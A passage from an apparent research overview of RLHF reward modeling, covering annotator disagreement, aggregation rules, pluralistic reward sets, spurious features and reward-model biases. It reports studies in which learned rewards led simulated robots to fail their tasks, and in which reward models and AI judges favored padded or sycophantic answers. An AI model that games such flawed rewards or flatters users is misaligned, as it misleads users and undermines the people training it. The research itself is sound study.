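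The learned ranking also depends on how often each candidate appears. If collectors draw both responses independently from a model, the same argument holds with each opponent weighted by its frequency. In the example, A gets the highest reward when C makes up less than 20% of the samples, and B does when C makes up more. A collector could therefore reverse the ranking of A and B by switching to a model that writes C more often, even with the same annotators.

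B is a reasonable compromise, since no annotator ranks it last and 40% rank A last. But the developer didn't choose this compromise, and the outcome depends on a response that everyone ranks below B.

### What comparisons leave out

Average win rates also don't measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose that reading about it lowers the benefit by one unit for each of these users, who make up 80% of the total, and raises it by twenty units for each of the other 20%. Mentioning the grant then raises the average benefit by 3.2 units, but responses that mention it lose 80% of the comparisons, so the reward model learns to score them lower.

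No algorithm can fix this using comparisons alone, because the labels would be the same if low-income students gained only a tenth of a unit each, in which case mentioning the grant would be a net loss. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved in general that comparisons from people with hidden differences are not always enough to determine which response has the highest average benefit. The reward does rank responses by average benefit if the hidden differences act like random noise that is equally large for every response. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving more weight to strong feelings would give the most influence to the people with the most extreme preferences.

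The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. In the example with A, B and C, the 60% who like A best could claim to rank the responses A, C, B. B's average win rate would drop to 0.4 and C's would rise to 0.5, so A would win with 0.6. To do this, annotators would have to know roughly how others vote. That is unlikely in ordinary paid labeling but easier to imagine for an organized group on a public voting site.

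### Does it matter who the annotators are?

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses to prompts about gender on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. The responses came from a model without safety training, and everyone rated items from the same pool of 1,761, so the groups did not differ in what they had asked about.

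Men were less likely than women to call a response toxic, with an odds ratio of 0.82. The paper describes this as men rating responses 18% less toxic, but the 18% is a difference in odds. If half of women agreed that a response was toxic, about 45% of men would. For emotional awareness, the odds of a higher rating were 1.27 times as high among conservatives as among liberals, and 1.44 times as high among Black participants as among White ones. People within each group also disagreed a lot. On toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.33 and 0.44 in every group.

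The researchers then used DPO to train seven language models on each group's ratings, with equal amounts of data from the groups they compared. On a scale from 0 to 1, models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than models trained on Black participants'. The scores came from GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with human experts 85% of the time on a sample of 50 responses, but its scores for emotional awareness may match some groups' judgments better than others'. The results therefore show that the choice of annotators changes the model, but not which version Black or conservative users would prefer.

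Every participant in PluriHarms rated every prompt, so we can see how much personal traits explain differences in judgment. Li and colleagues recorded demographics and psychological measures such as values and empathy. These traits explained 2.3% of the variance in harm ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved self-harm or crime, explained 27.3%. Li and colleagues point out that traits could not have explained much, because most of the variation was between prompts. Experience of online toxicity was one of the strongest predictors of higher ratings, and political differences in ratings were larger in combination with it. Race and income did not predict ratings on their own.

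Both studies suggest that demographic groups differ on average but that group membership poorly predicts an individual's answers. Xu and colleagues recommend using survey research methods: define the target population, recruit with quotas, and give more weight to the labels of underrepresented people. This is better than taking whoever signs up, but weighting changes only how much each person's choices count. A single reward will still rank responses by average win rate.

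### Ways of merging conflicting ratings

Ali and colleagues also compared five ways of handling disagreement. About three people rated each response, and they disagreed in roughly 85% of cases.

| What the researchers trained on | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| The average rating, rounded | −0.229 |
| The most common rating | −0.158 |
| One person's rating, chosen at random | −0.146 |
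| Only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

They conclude that disagreement contains useful information, because keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. But the methods produce different amounts of training data, which might explain much of the gap between the top and bottom rows. Keeping every rating gives about three times as many labels as the methods that produce one per response, and keeping only unanimous ratings discards about 85% of the responses.

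Averaging and majority voting are a fairer comparison because both give one label per response. Averaging did much better than majority voting and almost as well as keeping every rating, even though it hides who disagreed. A likely reason is that three people using a five-point scale often give three different ratings. The researchers broke such ties at random, so majority voting often meant using one person's rating, and it performed about as well as doing that every time. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against discarding ratings than for keeping each person's view separate.

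In Malaysia, Chua and colleagues asked whether choosing one winner hides other answers that people accept. They took 107 prompts based on local online discussions and had three models respond to each. Three raters from a pool of 20 marked each response as acceptable or not. For 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to a majority of raters. The third model's response was the single winner for only 14 prompts, but a majority accepted it for 73.

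These figures are less striking than they look, because the raters accepted 65% of all responses. If each rater had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. The raters' written reasons are better evidence that they had coherent grounds for accepting different answers. Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model. A Bradley-Terry reward model would give a runner-up only a slightly lower score, but a policy trained on that score could stop producing it.

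### Minority choices as memorized exceptions

A reward model can fit an unusual person's choices without learning anything from them that applies elsewhere. Verhoeven and colleagues showed this by comparing reward models trained with and without each preference pair in PRISM and Community Alignment. If the models give an annotator's choice an average probability of 0.9 after training on the pair and 0.3 without it, the difference of 0.6 measures how far they memorized that choice. The researchers held out all of a person's labels together, so the probability without the pair comes from models that learned nothing from that person. It measures how well other people's choices predict that person's.

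The models had to memorize the cases where annotators preferred very brief answers or refusals, as exceptions to a general rule favoring long, compliant responses. They applied the general rule to new pairs. A developer who checks only how well a reward model fits its training data could therefore wrongly conclude that it represents people with unusual tastes.

Some pairs remained hard to predict even after training. In PRISM, these often involved opinionated answers on controversial political topics, where the better answer depends on the reader's position. The reward model has no information about the reader, so it cannot match the preferences of both sides.

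Verhoeven and colleagues found that annotator information was the second most important group of features for predicting memorization in Community Alignment, where the models had memorized a recruitment wave. It was only modestly important in PRISM. They used a 1-billion-parameter reward model, and a smaller test with a larger model from the same family led to the same conclusions.

### Giving each response a range of rewards

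Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed that a reward model should output a distribution of rewards for each response instead of one number. In one version, the distribution is normal with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the chance that A beats B is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The spread represents hidden differences between annotators, so it doesn't shrink to zero as the data grows. In the example above, A wins 60% of the time against both B and C, even though B always beats C. No set of single scores fits this, but a wide distribution for A and narrow ones for B and C come close.

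They tested the idea on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The combined data given to the reward model does not include which instruction each annotator had. They then used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
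|---|---|---|---|
| One score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| One score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| One score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, ranked by 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distribution helped only when the researchers ranked responses by a pessimistic estimate, the first percentile, which penalizes answers that some annotators would strongly dislike. This is sensible for dangerous requests, but it would also suppress many responses to other requests. In the example with three responses, it would put A last, behind C, although 60% of annotators like A best. The distributions also show that people disagree about a response, but not which people hold which view. Their most dependable use may be to flag such responses for a person to examine.

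### Separate rewards for groups or individuals

A more direct solution is to train one reward model per group. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) object in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that somebody has to define the groups, that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and that small groups provide too little data. For example, dividing the participants in the study by Ali and colleagues by two countries, two genders, three political positions and five age bands would give 60 groups, each with an average of about 18 people and 91 toxicity ratings. Only 46 participants in the whole study were over 60.

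Personal rewards avoid the need to define groups but make the shortage of data worse. Li and colleagues report that adapting safety models to individual annotators significantly improved their predictions of harm ratings, though the predictions could still be much better. Each person in that study had rated 150 prompts, far more than most users would. Halpern and colleagues also warn of echo chambers. Developers can reduce this risk by personalizing only harmless matters, such as whether someone gets paragraphs or lists.

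### A set of rewards that matches the split

Halpern and colleagues propose using a small set of reward functions, each with a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the functions that prefer the first response equals the share of annotators who prefer it. For example, suppose 60% of annotators prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and all of them prefer B to C. One function that ranks the responses A, B, C with weight 0.6 and another that ranks them B, C, A with weight 0.4 would be perfectly calibrated. A developer would train a separate policy on each function.

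This method uses only how annotators split on each comparison, not who they are, so it can't recover the real groups. Suppose half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. The population then splits evenly on every comparison. It would also split evenly if half ranked them B, A, C and half C, A, B. The two populations produce identical data, although B is everyone's second choice in the first and A is in the second. Halpern and colleagues therefore look for any set of functions that reproduces the splits.

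They proved that finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, assuming P ≠ NP. But an approximately calibrated set can be small. To keep the average squared difference between the weights and the true shares to ε, a number of reward functions proportional to 1/ε is enough. They built their sets by adding reward models one at a time, training each on the errors that remained. The resulting sets had lower calibration error than the best possible single reward.

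The method needs several labels per pair, but many datasets have only one. Even three labels give only a rough estimate. If 60% of people prefer A, the share among three random annotators has a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. Running several policies is also expensive, and the developer has to decide which answer a user sees. Halpern and colleagues suggest showing several answers or merging them, letting users choose a policy, or picking one at random according to the weights. Random choice preserves variety across many users, but an individual might get a minority view and not know it. Developers can drop functions that disagree unusually often with the population, but they have to decide which views are too extreme to include.

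### What are annotators for?

The right way to handle disagreement depends on why a developer asks people for their judgments. Coyne (2026) distinguishes three reasons in the philosophical paper *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have the authority to decide how the system should behave because they represent the people it affects.

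| Role of annotators | Whom to recruit | How to treat disagreement | When designers may overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People who judge as the designers would | As noise | Whenever the designers disagree |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | As a sign of possible error | When the designers have better evidence |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | As part of the result | When there is better evidence of what the community thinks |
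| Authority | A random or representative sample | By a fair rule, such as a majority vote | Not merely because they think the annotators are wrong |

Coyne reads InstructGPT as an example of the first role. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened applicants partly by how often they agreed with the researchers' labels. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic's team instead let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter annotators by agreement, which fits the idea that the annotators were supplying evidence.

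A company that uses annotators both to reproduce its own views and to give the public a say may achieve neither. If it recruits a representative sample and then removes people who disagree with its staff, it has neither a faithful copy of its own views nor a legitimate public decision. Coyne warns that such a company could also appear to share responsibility for a model's behavior with the public while keeping all the control. Vague instructions cause a related problem. If annotators are told only to judge whether a response is harmless, some may apply what they take to be company policy, others their own standards, and others their community's.

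Researchers repaired the LMArena data by flipping 1,000 labels that favored unsafe answers. Whether this was justified depends on the voters' role. If voters are there to extend the developer's judgment, flipping their labels is routine correction. If they provide evidence about harm, flipping the labels is justified when the developer knows more about the danger than they do. Flipping would be hardest to justify if the voters had authority, but LMArena's visitors are not a representative sample, and no developer agreed to be bound by their votes. Few existing groups of annotators would meet Coyne's conditions for authority.

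Coyne recommends choosing the role annotators should play separately for each kind of question. A company may decide for itself whether its model sounds excited or neutral, but it should consult knowledgeable people about the dose of a medicine. It should find out whether the community considers a word offensive. Coyne favors giving annotators authority over politically controversial questions, such as whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. That last example is debatable, because the question of who won has a correct answer and a representative group could vote to withhold it.

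Separate processes also leave open how much weight each should get when they conflict, such as when the most helpful answer is also offensive. Coyne suggests asking again whether the designers, the evidence or a representative group should settle this. If a developer instead pools all the labels into one reward model, the mix of pairs in the data still determines these weights.

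## When does a reward model learn a feature nobody meant to reward?

Suppose annotators always choose the correct response, whatever its length, and the correct response is also the longer one in 80% of pairs. The reward model can compare lengths perfectly, but it has to estimate correctness from the text, and its estimate is right only 75% of the time, with errors that are independent of length. The reward model will then learn to reward length more heavily than correctness, even though the annotators never considered length.

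By Bayes' rule, each clue contributes its log odds to the prediction. Length contributes log(0.80/0.20), or 1.39, and the reading of correctness contributes log(0.75/0.25), or 1.10. If response A is longer and also looks correct, the log odds that it won are 2.49, a probability of 92%. If A is longer but B looks correct, the log odds are 1.39 − 1.10 = 0.29, so A still has a 57% probability of having won. The two clues conflict in 35% of pairs, and in all of them the model predicts that the longer response won. These weights give the lowest possible Bradley-Terry loss, so better optimization would not change them.

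If a collector balances the training data so that the correct response is longer in half of the pairs, length gets a weight of log(0.5/0.5), which is zero.

| How often the correct response is longer in the test | Accuracy after training on the original data | Accuracy after training on balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 20% | 20% | 75% |

A developer who tested both reward models on held-out pairs from the original source would pick the wrong one, because it scores 80% on those pairs and the balanced model scores 75%.

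Accuracy can also fail to reveal the problem at all. If the reading of correctness were right 85% of the time, its weight would be 1.73. It would then outweigh length whenever the two disagreed, and accuracy would be 85% in all three tests. But a longer response would still score 1.39 points higher than a shorter one that looked equally correct. If the two responses started out equally likely and β were 0.1, the best policy would make the longer one about a million times as likely as the shorter one.

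Unless a reward model measures correctness perfectly, it gives some weight to length, because length helps predict the part of correctness that the model misses.

### Robots that passed the test and failed the task

Researchers have known this problem for years as causal confusion, in which a model relies on something that accompanies the cause instead of the cause itself. It first got attention in imitation learning, where giving a model more information about its surroundings sometimes made it behave worse. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic study of it in rewards learned from preferences.

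The study used three simulated robot tasks with a known true reward. For each task, it trained a reward model on 52,326 comparisons labeled using the true reward, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on unseen pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
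| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards scored the failing policies above the successful ones, so these failures came from the rewards and not from the reinforcement learning. Annotator error wasn't the cause either, because there were no human annotators.

In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from in front of the face. The reward model should have learned to reward a small distance between spoon and mouth, but it learned to reward a low signed difference between their positions. The two are almost the same while the spoon stays in front of the mouth. Past the mouth, the signed difference keeps falling, so the learned reward was highest when the robot moved the spoon toward the back of the person's head. The training data had few examples from that region to correct this.

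In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. Its reward model could use the arm's joint angles and speeds, which the true reward doesn't directly depend on. Removing these distractor features improved the policy drastically, and performance fell almost in proportion to the number left in. Hiding some features that did matter also made the learned rewards worse, as we would expect from the length example.

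*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) compares the learning of unintended features by reward models to the game CoinRun, in which the coin was always on the right and agents learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. The reward in CoinRun was correct, but the agents learned the wrong goal. When the reward itself is wrong, a policy that optimizes it more successfully can do worse at the real task.

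### Labels as the outcomes of an experiment

To predict which comparisons a reward model will get wrong, we need to know when we can learn from the labels what people prefer, and when we can learn only what tended to go with the winning response. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use the statistics of medical trials to answer this. They treat the annotator as the patient, the comparison (a prompt x with responses A and B) as the treatment, and the label as the outcome.

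Write L(x; A, B) for the choice an annotator would make if shown that comparison, with 1 for A and 0 for B. Every annotator has such a potential choice for every comparison, including the vast majority that they never see. The goal is to know the average of L(x; A, B) across annotators for any comparison, because its log odds are the reward gap. The recorded labels reveal this average under three conditions:

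- Consistency: the recorded label is the choice the annotator would make in that comparison. This fails if, for example, people favor the response on the left and the dataset does not record which one that was.
- No unobserved confounding: the choices annotators would make are unrelated to which comparisons they receive.
- Overlap: every comparison has some chance of appearing in the data.

Overlap ensures that some annotators receive the comparison. Without confounding, those annotators would on average choose A at the same rate as everybody else. By consistency, their labels are the choices they would make. The share of them who choose A is therefore the share of all annotators who would choose A if shown the comparison.

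No dataset contains every possible text, so overlap cannot hold literally. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore restate it in terms of features. They assume that a limited set of features, such as accuracy, tone and length, determines the reward. Overlap then requires only that every combination of these features occur in the data. A reward model can predict the preference in a new pair from the labels on training pairs with the same features.

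Some combinations of features are rare for ordinary reasons. Complete answers are usually long, so few answers are both complete and short. Questions about work usually get formal answers, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the topic from that of the tone.

Features of the prompt matter too, even though both responses share the prompt. A prompt feature cancels out of the comparison only if it adds the same amount to every response's reward, but it often changes what makes a response good. For example, the ideal summary is shorter than the ideal story, so the effect of length depends on the task, and a reward model can't learn how long a story should be from a dataset of only summaries.

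Under these conditions, the effect of a single feature can be defined exactly, using pairs of responses that are identical except that A has the feature and B lacks it. The probability that people choose A, averaged over all settings of the other features, is called the average marginal component effect. A value of 50% means that the feature makes no difference. By comparison, Movva and colleagues held only length fixed.

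Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, apply the same reasoning to the inside of a reward model. The final layer usually computes the reward as a weighted sum of numbers that contain information about both core features, which the developer wants to reward, and spurious ones. Nothing in this design favors the core features, so training gives weight to any feature that helps predict the labels.

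A good test of whether a reward model has learned to reward length is whether the reward changes when somebody changes a response's length but not its quality. Yang and colleagues describe this test, but they state the ideal as a reward that is statistically independent of the spurious features, and they train their own reward model toward it. Independence is too strict as a definition. In the opening example, correct responses tend to be longer, so a reward based on correctness alone would still be higher on average for longer responses. Making it independent of length would discard some of the information about correctness.

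### How writing your own prompt creates confounding

Unlike overlap among features, which concerns the content of a pair, confounding concerns who labels it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that the second condition can easily break when the person who labels the responses also wrote the prompt, as happens on many platforms. In their example, medical experts ask about specialized topics, receive answers full of jargon, and prefer such answers. The experts' knowledge is a confounder because it influences both which responses they compare and which one they choose.

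A hypothetical example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose half of the annotators are doctors, and on specialized medical questions doctors choose the technical answer 80% of the time, while the other annotators choose it 30% of the time. If doctors write 90% of these questions, the technical answer wins 75% of the recorded comparisons. It would have won 55% if the same questions had been assigned to annotators at random. The learned reward gap between the technical answer and the alternative is therefore 1.10, when it should be 0.20 across all annotators.

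Whether this is a mistake depends on how developers use the reward model. If doctors keep asking 90% of the specialized questions, 75% is the right prediction of what the person asking will like. The prediction fails when patients start asking those questions, or when the reward model extends the preference for jargon to prompts that doctors rarely write.

Assigning prompts to annotators at random removes the confounding, but doctors and patients may still disagree. The single reward then reflects the average annotator and hides that disagreement. If the dataset records which annotators are doctors, the developer can instead estimate each group's preferences separately. This requires a stronger form of overlap, in which each group labels every relevant kind of comparison. If no patient labels a specialized question, no statistical adjustment can recover what patients would have chosen.

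### Two good qualities that usually go together

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used UltraFeedback, a dataset whose responses are scored for truthfulness and for following instructions, to test how much weak overlap matters. They defined the true reward as one quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score, and labeled each pair accordingly. They built training sets of 15,000 pairs each, varying the correlation between the two qualities from set to set, and trained the reward model on only the texts and labels.

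They tested each reward model on new pairs of the same kind and on conflicting pairs, where one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. The second column below gives the share of conflicting pairs we would expect at each correlation if the score differences were normally distributed. This share is 1/2 − arcsin(correlation)/π.

| Correlation in training | Expected share of conflicting pairs | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy on conflicting pairs |
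|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

A reward model can learn how much each quality counts only from pairs in which the qualities favor different responses. As the qualities become more correlated, the training set contains fewer of these pairs, and the reward model becomes less accurate on them. Its accuracy on pairs like those in the training set barely changes, so an ordinary held-out test would miss most of the decline.

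Conflicting pairs are harder to judge even at zero correlation, presumably because the advantages partly cancel and leave a smaller reward gap. The correlation therefore accounts only for the drop from 64.5% to 57.8%, not the whole difference between the last two columns. The correlation in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63, so the third row is close to what a developer would get without intervening.

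The true reward includes both qualities, so neither is spurious, but the reward model does not learn how to trade one off against the other. Developers who watch only for superficial features such as length and formatting would not notice this problem. More data should help in this case, because every combination of the two qualities still occurs. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe the loss of accuracy as a statistical problem that unlimited data would solve.

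### Helpfulness, harmlessness and the missing combinations

The second experiment combines confounding with missing overlap. In HH-RLHF, annotators who judged helpfulness mostly wrote requests for assistance, while those who judged harmlessness wrote prompts meant to provoke harmful behavior. The annotator's objective therefore determines the type of prompt, and the data contains no helpfulness judgments for the provocative prompts.

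Siththaranjan and colleagues had already added artificial labels for these missing combinations, which let Kobalczyk and van der Schaar control how often the objective matched the prompt type across 30,000 training examples. At 100%, the data has the same structure as the original, and at 50%, the objective and prompt type are unrelated. The reward model was always given the objective but not the prompt type.

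The table compares three reward model designs by their accuracy on mismatched cases, such as judging helpfulness on a provocative prompt. The simplest takes the objective as one more input. The second builds a shared description of the text and has a separate output for each objective. The third adds a small network to predict the objective from the shared description, and trains the description to make this prediction fail, so that the reward model relies less on the type of prompt.

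| Training examples where objective and prompt type match | Objective as input | Separate outputs | Separate outputs with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |

With no mismatched examples in training, every design did only slightly better than guessing, and the two more elaborate designs did slightly worse than the simplest. The design mattered a lot once training included some mismatched examples. With 20% mismatched examples, the adversarial model beat the simplest model trained on a fully mixed dataset.

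This improvement came with a small loss of accuracy on matched cases. The adversarial model's accuracy was 68.4% with no mismatched training examples, 67.9% when 20% were mismatched, and 66.3% with full mixing. Collectors may therefore be able to get much of the benefit without randomizing everything, by assigning a minority of prompts to annotators who would not have written them.

The reward model in the experiment has an advantage because each annotator's objective is known. Real datasets seldom record this objective, and without it a developer could not train separate outputs. The labels for mismatched cases are also artificial, so the percentages may differ from those that people's own choices would produce.

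### Two routes to a spurious weight

Poor overlap is a shortage of informative pairs, which a larger dataset can eventually fix. More data would not fix the opening example, where the weight on length would stay at 1.39 even with a billion pairs. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) develops a theory of weights that remain even with unlimited data.

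The theory is easiest to follow with one core feature and one spurious feature. Let μ_c be the winner's average lead over the loser in the core feature, and μ_s its average lead in the spurious feature. Let ρ be the average product of the two leads, which measures how far they go together. Scale both features so that the average squared difference within a pair is 1. In this case, the solution that Moya and colleagues derive for DPO simplifies to

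weight on the spurious feature = (2/β) × (μ_s − ρ × μ_c) / (1 − ρ²).

Setting β to 1 gives the result for an ordinary reward model. In the opening example, the longer response wins 80% of the time and loses 20%, so μ_s is 0.6. The same calculation gives 0.5 for μ_c and 0.3 for ρ. With these values, the formula gives length a weight of 0.99 and correctness a weight of 0.70, while the exact weights are 1.39 and 1.10. The formula's estimates are too low because it assumes small reward gaps. Moya and colleagues saw the same kind of underestimate in simulations with larger gaps.

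A spurious feature can get weight by two routes, which *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) summarizes. Spurious differences can predict the winner directly, or they can correlate with core differences that predict it. The first route requires μ_s to be nonzero, and the second requires ρ to be nonzero. The original paper's main theorem says that if either condition holds, the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero, meaning that it is zero only when the terms from the two routes cancel exactly.

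The word "inherit" is a little misleading about the final weights, because the formula subtracts ρ × μ_c. The sign of a feature's weight depends on whether winners have more of the feature than we would expect from their core features. Suppose better responses tend to be longer, but winners are no longer than losers on average. The weight on length is then negative. The winners' higher quality should have made them longer, so annotators must have favored shorter responses among equally good ones.

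### The exception that matters

The theorem assumes that the score is a weighted sum of features and that training changes only the weights. It also assumes that reward gaps stay small, that no feature is an exact combination of the others, and that changing a spurious feature while holding the core features fixed leaves people's preferences unchanged.

We should expect exact cancellation if the last assumption holds and the model also has perfect access to the core features. Suppose annotators follow a Bradley-Terry model with weight w on the core feature alone. For small gaps, the winner's average lead is w/2 in the core feature and ρ × w/2 in the spurious feature. So μ_s equals ρ × μ_c, and the spurious weight is zero. The formula is no longer exact for larger gaps, but the spurious weight is still zero for a model trained to convergence on unlimited data. This is because fitting the Bradley-Terry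 loss recovers the true weights when the model has the right form and all the right features, however strongly the spurious features correlate with them.

In the opening example also, if the reward model measured correctness perfectly, μ_c would be 1 and ρ would be 0.6. Since μ_s is also 0.6, the weight on length would be 0.6 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.

A correlation between a spurious feature and a core one is not enough to give the spurious feature a lasting weight. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a blog post about the original paper, overstates the problem when it says that under the paper's assumptions these methods will put nonzero weight on spurious features, even with infinite data. The averages and correlations would rarely cancel exactly if they were set at random, but they cancel automatically when annotators respond only to core features. For the weight to last,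 something else has to go wrong, and whether more data will help depends on what it is.

| Why a spurious feature gets weight | Does more data of the same kind remove it? |
|---|---|
| The model reads the core features imperfectly, and the spurious feature helps fill the gap | Only if the extra data improves the reading |
| Annotators respond to the feature themselves | No |
| Training stops early or penalizes large weights | Only with longer training or a weaker penalty |
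| Too few pairs separate the features | Yes, but possibly slowly |

The second row describes many real datasets, and it violates the paper's assumption that changing a spurious feature alone leaves the preference unchanged. Moya and colleagues say that spurious features can come from, for example, annotators who prefer the longer of two equally good responses. But changing only the length does change these annotators' preference, so calling length "spurious" reflects the developer's decision that it shouldn't count.

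The third row follows from how training starts. Before the model has learned anything, each weight moves in proportion to the winner's average lead in that feature. With perfect reading of correctness, the weight on length would at first grow 60% as fast as the weight on correctness and only later fall back to zero. Moya and colleagues simulated annotators who respond only to core features. The spurious weights overshot, drifted down, and were still above the predicted level after 15,000 training steps. Developers often go through preference data only once, so training of a real model may stop while such a weight is still large.

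### Does more data help in practice?

Moya and colleagues divide a model's error on new data into two parts. One comes from having a finite sample and shrinks as the dataset grows. The other comes from the difference between the training data and the data the model meets in use, and adding more pairs does not change it. Relying on a spurious feature does no harm if the feature predicts winners equally well in training and in use. If that relationship changes, the harm grows with both the weight the model gives the feature and the size of the change.

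The researchers checked this on small neural networks, scrambling the core and spurious features together so that the network had to learn to tell them apart. In the test, they reversed the relationship between the spurious features and quality. Accuracy was about 25%, well below guessing, and stayed there as the training set grew 64-fold, from 2,000 pairs to 128,000. This doesn't prove that no amount of data would be enough.

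In one test, the language model Llama 3.2 1B chose between two hotels based on written profiles. Price, distance and star rating were among the features that determined which hotel was better. Other features, such as the building's age, the size of the lobby and the number of employees, did not matter but had a 0.99 correlation with quality in training. After DPO, the model chose correctly 92% of the time on hotels like those in training, 74% when the irrelevant features no longer predicted quality, and 64% when the correlation was reversed.

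The model had evidently learned something about price, distance and rating, since a model that relied only on the irrelevant details would have scored far below 50% in the reversed test. A correlation of 0.99 is also much stronger than the 0.63 between the two qualities in UltraFeedback, so the size of the drop is not a reliable estimate of what would happen with ordinary preference data.

*Selective Tie Learning* repeats the hotel task, but here a hotel's quality depends on price, distance, rating and a random amount fixed for each hotel. If the profile does not show that random amount, and irrelevant details such as lobby size correlate with overall quality, then lobby size carries information about quality that price, distance and rating do not. Even a model that used those three perfectly would predict the labels better by also using lobby size.

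## Do reward models and AI judges exaggerate human biases?

We can test whether real reward models give weight to features that people don't value by comparing a model's choices with people's choices on pairs of responses that differ in one feature and as little else as possible. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for five features common in AI-written text: length, structure (mostly list formatting), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

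### Rewriting each response twice

To make a pair of responses that differ mainly in jargon, for example, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite a response with more jargon, then rewrite that version to take the jargon out. They compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original because a rewrite may also fix an awkward sentence or add a phrase GPT-4o often uses, and the reward model might be reacting to those changes instead of the jargon. Such changes should appear in both rewrites and mostly cancel out.

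The researchers tested 100 pairs for each feature. For length, structure and jargon, the prompts were short questions from Chatbot Arena. Testing for sycophancy requires a user with an opinion, so they generated questions that express one, such as whether modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques. For vagueness, they used questions about research on language processing, where a vague answer is clearly a flaw. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Crowdworkers in the United States and the United Kingdom judged the pairs for four of the features. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves, because those questions often required specialist knowledge.

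The study measured skew, the share of pairs in which the model prefers the response with more of the feature, and miscalibration, the share in which the model and the human majority make different choices. The ideal skew is the rate at which people prefer the response with more of the feature, rather than 50%, because people may have good reasons to like features such as lists.

### Where models and people differed

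The four reward models in the study disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average.

| Feature added | How often people preferred it | How often the reward models preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | About as often as the models | 89.5% |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Vagueness | Much less often than the models | About 61% |
| Sycophancy | About 50% | Somewhat less often than people |

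The reward models favored structured answers about as much as people did. They usually chose padded answers, which people usually rejected. Jargon had little effect on their choices, so they hadn't learned people's dislike of it. On average, the five features had a correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. "Exaggerate" doesn't quite describe this difference, because the correlations have opposite signs.

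The researchers also tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as AI judges. These models chose the more sycophantic response about 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The prompt asked only which response was better and included no rubric that rewarded agreement. All three are now older models, and GPT-4o was judging its own text.

All four reward models were trained on the same 80,000 or so pairs, assembled by the company Skywork. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of them. When only one response was structured, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time, although the crowdworkers disliked jargon when it was the main difference between responses. This looks like the confounding described earlier. People who know a subject use more technical terms, so annotators may have chosen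 those answers for their content while the reward models attributed some of that preference to the jargon. The researchers offer another explanation, that a feature is easier to notice when everything else is held fixed.

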